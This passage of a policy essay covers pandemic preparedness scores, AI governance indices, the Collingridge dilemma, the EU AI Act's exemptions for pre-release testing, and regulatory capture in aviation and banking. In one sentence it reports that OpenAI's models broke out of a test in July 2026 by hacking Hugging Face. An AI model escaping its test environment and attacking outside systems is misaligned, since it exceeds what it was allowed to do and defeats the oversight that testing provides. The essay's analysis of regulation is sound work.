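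Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between countries' 2019 scores and their deaths per head depended heavily on when it was measured. The study covered major EU countries and Britain, which are close together and have fairly similar age structures. Goldschmidt gives the number of countries as 20, but the paper names only 19. The correlation was +0.52 in July 2020 and had disappeared by the end of that year. It then turned negative, reaching −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021, so countries with higher scores now tended to have fewer deaths per head.

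The virus had spread while the scores stayed the same. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries in Goldschmidt's sample with the lowest death rates in July 2020, and among the five with the highest a year later. Vietnam, which was not in the sample, had a similar reversal. Several writers praised it in 2020 for doing so well with a score of only 49.1, but the Delta variant later overwhelmed its defences, and by September 2021 it was recording over 13,000 cases a day.

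This is only a partial defense of the index. With 20 countries, the usual margin of error around the correlation of −0.55 extends from about −0.14 to −0.80. National income per head predicted excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) as well as the index did with its 140 questions. The correlations were −0.71 for income and −0.69 for the index.

### Correcting for missing deaths and for wealth

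Official counts can make a well-prepared country look worse than a poorly prepared one because it records more of its deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that by the end of 2021 high-income countries had recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths, compared with about 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. At those rates, if a country in each group lost 1,000 people per million, the high-income country would report about 750 deaths per million and the sub-Saharan country about 90.

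After correcting for missing deaths and for age, and allowing for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10 per cent higher score was associated with a death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days. Over 300 days the difference was about 10 per cent, and the margin of error just reached zero.

The correction is sensible, but it replaces recorded deaths with estimates from a model. Where officials recorded few deaths, the modellers had to infer the number from other information. If that information resembles what went into the index, the index and the estimates will agree partly for that reason. One author worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index. The main analysis also used the index's 2021 edition.

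*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared excess deaths in 59 countries. Across all the countries, higher capacity scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

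This can happen even if the score is no help in comparing countries within a group. Suppose advanced economies score around 58 and have 5 per cent more deaths than normal, while emerging economies score around 47 and have 15 per cent more. Across all the countries, a higher score will go with fewer excess deaths. But the score could be useless for comparing Italy with Spain, because it would mostly reflect which countries are rich.

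The July 2026 results don't prove that preparedness is useless. Splitting 59 countries leaves two smaller groups with a narrower range of scores, so a real effect is harder to detect. If capable government helped to make some countries rich, comparing only countries at similar levels of development also removes part of its effect. A more basic problem is that Jang and colleagues, too, used the 2021 index, which was compiled after the pandemic began. They treat it as a measure of lasting capacity, which may be reasonable, but 2021 scores can't show whether scores published in 2019 could have predicted the deaths of 2020.

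Even an accurate measure of capacity would have to predict what governments would choose to do, which Goldschmidt calls "a seemingly quixotic quest". For instance, Prasiska and colleagues partly blame America's high death rate on conflicting guidance from President Trump and public health experts, but the index did not measure whether a president would follow expert advice.

### One country, two performances

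In the 2019 index, the United States scored 98.2 for early detection and reporting, the highest of any country. In January 2020 its public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), designed a test for the new virus. The CDC sent kits to state laboratories in early February, many of which found that the kits gave false signals on samples without the virus. The CDC later found both contamination and a flaw in the design.

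Other laboratories could have filled the gap, but once the government had declared an emergency, they needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their own tests. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February. South Korea had confirmed its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States, and had approved a private company's test by 4 February. The contaminated kit might have been bad luck, but the United States could not track the virus's spread for weeks because it had no substitute test.

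In May 2020 the same federal government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, buy and deliver vaccines. It backed six candidates using three technologies, and paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In December the FDA authorised two, one from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech and one from Moderna, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccinating people went much less well than buying the vaccines. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

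Capacity therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the state. The United States had excellent scientists and plenty of money throughout. For the vaccines, it could use them to place large orders with companies that already knew how to run trials and factories. For the test, it relied on one agency to make the product, and on rules that slowed down everyone else. The overall score of 83.5 does not show this difference, and in this case the separate detection score did not either.

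Judging Warp Speed requires estimating what the companies would have done without it. Pfizer and BioNTech began working together on the vaccine in March 2020. In early May, before the government announced the programme, they said they hoped to supply millions of doses that year and hundreds of millions in 2021. Pfizer took no federal money for development. In July it accepted an order for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the vaccine succeeded. Britain authorised the vaccine nine days before the United States did. Warp Speed probably made little difference to when this vaccine was ready, though the order reduced Pfizer's risk and secured doses for Americans.

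Moderna depended much more on the government. It had never brought a product to market, it had designed the vaccine with government scientists, and federal money paid for much of the vaccine's development, including the large trial. But some of that money arrived in April, before Warp Speed existed, and in May Moderna raised over $1 billion from investors. Its vaccine would probably have come later without federal support, but it is hard to say how much later, or how much of the difference was due to Warp Speed.

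The programme's clearest addition was to pay for several rival vaccines at once. If each of six candidates had an independent, even chance of success, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. A company would not normally finance five competitors to get those odds. Paying early also saves time. If a factory takes four months to equip, starting before the trial results can bring large deliveries forward by four months, but the money is wasted if the vaccine fails.

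Part of the benefit to Americans may also have come at other countries' expense. A new production line increases the supply of vaccine, but an order that moves one country to the front of the queue does not. An estimate of what Warp Speed achieved for the world should count only the doses it added to the global supply or made available sooner.

### Scores for governing AI

Several indices now score countries on their readiness for AI, including the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and the AGILE Index. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) argues that such indices copy a weakness of older cybersecurity scores, which rate national institutions and treat the rating as a measure of how well people are protected. The paper imagines a household in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but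 a domestic worker there may not know that a camera in the living room is streaming to someone's phone, or where she could complain. A country can also score well for running an awareness campaign even if few people heard it.

The AI indices don't agree with one another either. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven indices in which the average correlations were only 33 to 47 per cent, so a country's position must depend a good deal on which index one consults. Closer agreement would not be enough reason to trust them, since the two assessments of pandemic preparedness agreed closely and both failed their first test.

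*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute (April 2026), proposes rating individual arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The dimensions come from Rost's companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). The table shows the ratings for the software that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

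| Dimension | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the authorities give reasons that the people affected could accept? | Strained |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what happens, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Strained |
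| Subsidiarity | Do decisions rest at the lowest level that can make them well? | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Adequate |

These are mainly questions about whether authority is legitimate. None directly covers whether a government would notice a danger in time or could reach agreement with its rivals, so a regulator could do well on all six and still act too late.

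Rost designed the framework, chose the six cases and gave all 36 ratings. Rost acknowledges this and calls for independent raters, because another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. In Rost's ratings, legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. But Rost can't tell from them whether more capable AI causes the strain or whether the most capable systems have weaker rules. The choice of cases is also debatable. Rost set out to include AI arrangements already in operation, but one case is the international system of nuclear inspections, which Rost uses as an analogy. China is missing because Rost does not read Chinese well enough to assess its regulations.

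### How to validate an AI score

The simplest check would be to have other people repeat the ratings without seeing the originals. Some of their answers would match by chance, so researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 24 of Rost's 36 ratings, or 67 per cent, and chance alone would produce 30 per cent agreement. Kappa would be about 0.52, meaning that their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. This would show that the raters understood the questions in a similar way, but not that highly rated arrangements work better.

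Capacity scores have to predict something. Their compilers could publish them with a list of the outcomes they should predict and a date for checking, and leave them unchanged until then. The scores should predict those outcomes better than national income does, and distinguish between countries with similar incomes. The 2019 health index had the advantage of being published before the pandemic, but its compilers could not have known that one would test it so soon.

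The choice of outcome matters just as much. Counting reported AI accidents would repeat the mistake of counting reported COVID-19 deaths, because a country with good inspectors would find more accidents and look more dangerous. A better test would give every regulator the same problem, as the study with the undeliverable letters did. For example, researchers could report an identical flaw in a widely used AI system to each country's regulator, and record how many days passed before anyone investigated it and how many before the company fixed it. Some regulators might investigate quickly but have no power to order a repair, so researchers should publish the two figures separately instead of averaging them into one score.

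## Acting before a technology's effects are known

A regulator that fixes a reported flaw within a week still acts after the flaw has appeared. For some technologies that may be too late, but a government that acts sooner has to choose a rule before it knows what the technology will do.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change (the information problem). By the time the effects are obvious, companies have built factories, customers rely on the product and engineers have designed other things around it, so changing it is slow and expensive (the entrenchment problem). For example, banning leaded petrol in 1923 would have affected a few companies and filling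 stations. By the 1970s, refineries and car engines depended on lead, and removing it from American petrol took more than twenty years.

According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Collingridge thought it more promising to keep decisions flexible or reversible than to rely on better forecasting. He later called his approach "intelligent trial and error", which means taking small steps, spreading decisions among many people, choosing designs that are easy to alter and looking for mistakes early. For example, an electricity company unsure about a new type of reactor would build one small plant before ordering twenty large ones, so that a fault discovered in the fifth year would close only one plant.

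An early rule is easier to justify if officials can correct it later. Suppose a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of being seriously harmful and, if it is, waiting for proof would cost €30 billion in damage and repairs. An early rule would cost €1 billion and have an even chance of targeting the right danger. It would prevent an expected loss of €0.75 billion (0.05 × 0.5 × €30 billion), less than the rule would cost. But if officials could drop the rule once tests found no danger, and this cut its expected cost to €0.3 billion, the rule would be worth adopting.

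Just Security compares this remedy to shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted, because being able to change a rule later does not help much if the harm cannot be undone.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others have described a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that AI is especially hard to keep up with because even a system's developers may not know at first what it can do. The pacing problem overlaps with the Collingridge dilemma but differs from it, because a legislature that could pass laws overnight would still lack information about a new technology's effects, and even a well-understood technology could change faster than a slow legislature could respond.

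### Where the argument holds

The case for acting early rests on five claims, and only some of them are true of every technology:

1. Nobody can foresee the effects at the start. This is always partly true. Winter and Bullock give the example of an American law of 1992 on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. But ignorance is rarely complete, and scientists warned General Motors about lead very early. Some of the information problem is a failure to look.
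2. The effects appear only after wide use. This is true of rare or gradual harms. A trial with 3,000 volunteers has about a 97 per cent chance of missing a fatal side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. It is false of many common or immediate harms, which a small trial can reveal.
3. Change becomes expensive later. This is true of most successful technologies, but the expense varies enormously. Replacing the gas in a spray can is much easier than replacing a country's power stations.
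4. Law changes more slowly than the technology. This is true only of fast technologies. American officials had decades to deal with leaded petrol.
5. Nobody can undo the harm done in the meantime. This is true of an escaped virus that spreads between people, and probably of a dangerous AI model that its developer has published for anyone to copy. It is less true of software that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off.

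Waiting is most dangerous when a technology spreads quickly and is hard to withdraw. A government loses much less by waiting on a slow, reversible technology, provided it uses the time to learn.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium with other strains that live in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists seem to have observed it.

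In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Experiments judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones at all. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their federal funding, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them.

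The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. By then researchers had better evidence. They had found that the laboratory strain was bad at colonising the human gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

No known epidemic came from this research. That alone doesn't show whether the restrictions were needed, just as the lack of major failures after the Y2K repairs doesn't show whether those repairs were needed. But scientists went on to do vastly more experiments under much weaker rules, and still no epidemic followed. This is good evidence that most of the experiments restricted in 1976 were never very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about those that remained under strict control, such as work with genes for deadly toxins.

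James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it, and the rules did hinder researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory in England. The team lost the race to the American company Genentech, which used synthetic DNA that the guidelines did not cover. Even so, the early caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974. It delayed some research by a year or two but gave them time to find out whether their fears were justified.

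Several things made early action easier than usual. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same few public funders. The people who understood the technology best had raised the alarm themselves. Hardly anyone had a commercial interest yet, since Genentech was founded only in 1976. Scientists could also test for the main feared hazards on a small scale. The NIH could revise its guidelines without a vote in Congress, which considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. If Congress had written the 1976 rules into law, relaxing them would probably have taken much longer.

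AI lacks most of these advantages. Just Security notes that universities released most significant machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of several dozen. Many AI researchers have warned of the risks, as Berg did, but they work for competing companies with a lot of money at stake.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. Most other uses would face few or no new rules. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because the same model can be used both to write a poem and to screen a job application.

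OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still working on the EU's AI Act. They added rules for general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for leaving the most powerful ones to voluntary codes. Negotiators reached a deal that December. Parliament and the governments approved the law in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

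That was 39 months after the proposal. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR, which measured how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would grow almost fiftyfold in 39 months. The systems that the Act now covers can do far more than those its drafters had seen, though the ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make them more dangerous.

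Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent figure often cited in news reports applies to the banned practices.

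| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
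| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The new dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. So the dates moved mainly because the people responsible for putting the original law into practice had not finished their work, rather than because technology such as recruitment software had changed too much for the law to keep up.

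The delay may also have lasting effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that if a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. The law itself therefore creates a small entrenchment problem, because companies have sixteen more months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

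Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU delayed the requirements instead of correcting them. Both criticisms could be right. If the requirements are excessive, the delay leaves companies preparing for bad rules, and if they are sensible, it leaves people without protection.

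The dates had not moved again by early December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December. On the same day, generative AI systems on the market before August lost their temporary exemption from marking their output as artificial. The Commission is also addressing some newer uses of AI through other laws. PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul* describes an 11 November proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which would let shoppers decide how freely an AI agent can spend their money.

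### Tests before release

The AI Act largely follows the model of product safety law, in which the main duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company does this when it first makes a model available commercially, even free of charge. Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

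These exemptions make sense for most products. A toy that breaks in the factory doesn't hurt a child, and requiring companies to report every failed prototype would mostly produce paperwork. But the exemptions work badly when the test itself is dangerous. The rules agreed at Asilomar applied to laboratory experiments because scientists feared that bacteria could escape from the laboratory. Rules that applied only once a bacterium was sold would not have covered that risk.

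The same problem arises if an AI system can break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they hacked the company Hugging Face. A New York Times report in The Indian Express says it was unclear how enforcement applied to the incident. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is uncertain whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world test.

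Lawyers disagree about how far the exemptions reach. Weil's *are you a gpai model provider* says a model used only inside a company is generally outside the Act if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt just because they never release it. Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

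According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle, and with it the provider's duties, begins with the large training run at the start of its development. A company that releases a model may therefore have to account for much of what happened before the release, while one that keeps its model to itself may have no duties to the regulator. During testing, even the company may not know which case will apply to it.

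The official code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, creates a further tension. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of serious risk. But a company is most likely to use that ability internally, in models it has not released. Legislators could have addressed internal use directly, as California did in SB 53, which requires the largest developers of advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

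### Was the Act built to be updated?

Defenders of the Act reply that lawmakers expected the technology to change. Regulators can demand information, send in outside experts, order a company to fix a model and ultimately block it across the EU. None of these powers depends on predicting exactly what a model will do. However, the office responsible is short of staff.

The Commission can also change parts of the Act without a full new law. It can alter the amount of computing power above which it presumes a model carries serious risks, and it can add new high-risk uses within areas the Act already lists. Parliament and the national governments can object, but they do not have to negotiate a new text.

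Winter and Bullock acknowledge these tools, but quote the criticism that the "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". For example, the Act regulates models, not the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one, which would bring its own duties. The Commission also cannot change the research exemptions, the banned practices or the starting dates alone. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for thresholds and lists, and weakest for the gap that matters most for dangerous tests.

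Even the frozen parts can change quickly if politicians want them to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight months later with a new ban added. Agreeing on what to change seems to be the slow part. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that some members of the European Parliament want to add rules on liability for AI harms, while Raposo and other critics want fewer duties. Valérie Hayer, another member, said that when Parliament adopted the Act, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", and that it now had to adapt.

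### Rules that expire, adjust or wait

The simplest way to make early rules easier to correct is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This removes obsolete rules without anyone having to campaign against them, but it can also remove useful ones. An American law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget, even though members of both parties wanted to keep it. Congress later revived it temporarily. Companies may also put off expensive safety work if they expect a rule to expire. Sunset clauses therefore seem better suited to restrictions that may prove unnecessary than to powers for collecting information.

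A scheduled review keeps the rule in force but makes officials reconsider it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI controls, along with any accidents and near misses, every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested this framework. Frequent reviews take officials' time away from enforcing the rules and make it harder for a company to plan a product that takes two years to build. A review also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol asked for further research, but no one had a deadline or a budget for it.

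Governments can also write rules that take effect only when something measurable happens. For example, a developer might need outside inspectors once its model could help a beginner to make a biological weapon. Such triggers avoid burdening harmless models and let people who disagree about the future agree on a rule today. But officials need time to respond after the trigger, and the technology will keep improving in the meantime. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *T* months, the trigger has to be no higher than:

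dangerous level / 2^(*T*/*d*)

If a capability doubles every seven months and a government takes fourteen months to respond, the trigger for action needs to be a quarter of the dangerous level, because the capability will double twice before the response takes effect. A slower government needs a lower trigger, which will catch more models that would never have become dangerous. This calculation is useful only if someone can measure the capability and knows roughly where the danger begins.

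Training cost is relatively easy to measure, but a fixed cost threshold can quickly stop identifying the most capable models. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, so it was never tested in practice, but Winter and Bullock argue that the bill would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model whose underlying version had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments.

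Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the covered models and update the definition. But unelected officials would then gain more control over an important industry, and small companies would lose the assurance that a fixed limit gives them. The drafters of SB 1047 considered a more flexible definition, and probably added the cost limit to reassure start-ups.

*Radical Optionality* mainly proposes that governments build their powers and expertise before deciding whether to restrict AI. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody knows how, that it will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. They estimate that one proposed American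 reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

This is close to Collingridge's remedy, since it keeps several choices open. It also fits the history of leaded petrol, where the Surgeon General saw a possible danger but had no power to control the fuel. But Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparations, because the stakes are so high that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. That argument would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, so it does not help a government choose between them.

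Libertarians object that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits that he can't rule out such abuse, but replies that if the public suddenly demands regulation, even AI companies may prefer a competent regulator. The opposite risk is that a new government will discard these powers. Officials proposed the American reporting rule under President Biden, then abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

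People who think the danger is close raise a different objection, that preparation does not reduce the risk until someone acts. Winter and Bullock accept that stricter rules may become necessary, but a government that has built the powers must still decide when the evidence is strong enough to use them. If it waits for proof of a fast and irreversible harm, it could be well informed and still act too late. It could make such a delay less likely by agreeing in advance on some triggers for using the powers, while companies do not yet know which of them will be affected.

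## Expertise and dependence on the regulated industry

A trigger for using new powers helps only if officials can tell when a model has reached it. The company that built the model will normally know first. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI companies have no legal duty to disclose most of what they know about using AI to automate AI research.

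Companies know much more about their products than regulators do, which economists call information asymmetry. Companies run the products, so they hold the data. They can usually pay more than a government for people who understand the data, and those people often design the safety tests. The makers of leaded petrol had these advantages. General Motors controlled the results of the federal animal tests, and the Ethyl Corporation employed the leading expert.

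A company can mislead an honest regulator by submitting only its favourable test results, without falsifying any. Suppose a dangerous product has an even chance of passing a safety test. If the company runs five independent tests, it has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.5⁵). The regulator could require companies to register every test in advance, but it would need to know enough about the product to decide which tests count. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a regulator can order a company to be open about its system and still be unable to judge whether it has been.

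### Honest dependence and capture

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that expert agencies know more than legislatures and courts do and may have different goals. Regulators have the same two problems with companies. A dependent regulator wants to protect the public but has to rely on the industry for knowledge, while a captured regulator serves the industry's interests.

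The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is the normal case, because industries seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in a 2014 book, under which anyone alleging capture must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry caused the shift.

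The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring fifty engineers would help a dependent regulator, but a captured one could ignore their advice.

A regulator captured by industry and an honest one that relies on industry expertise can look the same from outside. Both approve dangerous products and hire people from the industry. A former company engineer might be biased, or might be the only official who can interpret the test results. Even a long run of decisions in the industry's favour could come from either kind of regulator, because when a company selects the evidence, an honest regulator's mistakes will tend to favour the company.

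What regulators do once they have the facts is more revealing. Ignorance is a poor explanation if managers overrule their own specialists after a company complains. Managers who change course as soon as independent evidence arrives are more likely to have depended on the company for information. It also helps to check whether regulators with weaker ties to the company reach a different decision on the same facts.

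### What regulators learned from air crashes

Civil aviation is probably the best example of regulators learning about a complicated technology that other people build. They learn mainly through certification and crash investigation. In certification, the manufacturer must show the regulator, through calculations, ground tests and test flights, that a new type of airliner meets published standards before it can carry passengers. After a crash, a body separate from the regulator recovers the wreckage and flight recorders, works out what happened, publishes its findings and recommends changes. Under international rules, its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

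In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight over the Mediterranean. Government scientists at Farnborough put another Comet's cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped in water to imitate the pressure changes of flight. After about 3,000 real and simulated flights, the metal tore near the corner of a window. In an earlier test by the manufacturer, de Havilland, a cabin section had lasted more than five times as long, but previous, harsher tests had accidentally strengthened that section. De Havilland was apparently honest, but its test was still badly misleading. Because investigators published their results, rival manufacturers could avoid the same fault.

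Regulators also learned to collect information that no single company had. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots might not report their mistakes to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because it can punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA promptly.

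Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Regulators don't deserve all the credit. Airlines would have wanted reliable jet engines anyway, because breakdowns are expensive and crashes drive away customers and raise insurance premiums. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines' share prices fell after crashes caused by pilot error, but not significantly after crashes that were not the airline's fault.

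Engineering and regulation often worked together. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The FAA made it compulsory on large airliners after the Virginia crash. In the 1990s some airlines ordered an improved version before the FAA required it, so the requirement may mainly have led reluctant airlines to adopt it sooner.

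Comparing countries helps to separate the causes, because airlines worldwide fly the same models of aircraft. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures for 2018–2022, the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times that in the safest group. Aircraft design can't explain much of that gap. Good regulation explains only part of it, because the safest countries are mostly rich and also have better airports, radar and pilot training. As with the pandemic scores, it is hard to separate the effects of capable government from those of wealth. Public bodies probably contribute most clearly by sharing lessons between competitors, which an airline has little reason to do by itself.

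### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Since at least the 1950s it has let some of the manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them under the FAA's supervision. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

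The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but did not fully explain the change to the FAA. Officials who set the training requirements agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful it was. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

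On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. MCAS had responded to a false sensor reading in both cases.

Before the first crash, the FAA's failure seems to have been mostly one of dependence on Boeing, made worse by deception. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

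The FAA's next decisions are harder to explain by ignorance. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying, with a reminder to pilots about emergency procedures, while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, after Boeing objected, FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

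The best evidence of capture here is that specialists were overruled. The late grounding is weaker evidence, because the delay was only two days and FAA officials said they were waiting for data linking the crashes.

The FAA delegated in some form throughout the decades when flying became safer, and the figure of 1 in 13.7 million includes both MAX crashes, so the MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails. But a regulator that delegates has to know which parts to check itself. MCAS seemed minor when Boeing first described it, and the FAA had too little information to notice that it had become more important.

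### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank supervisors went further and let companies supply the measurements on which their own legal limits depended. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, set out how much capital banks needed to absorb losses. Capital here means money from shareholders, which a bank doesn't have to repay. The basic rule was:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

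Large banks could calculate the risk weight using their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. A bank with €100 million of loans and a risk weight of 50 per cent needed €4 million of capital. If its model cut the weight to 20 per cent, the bank needed only €1.6 million and could use the other €2.4 million to lend more or pay dividends.

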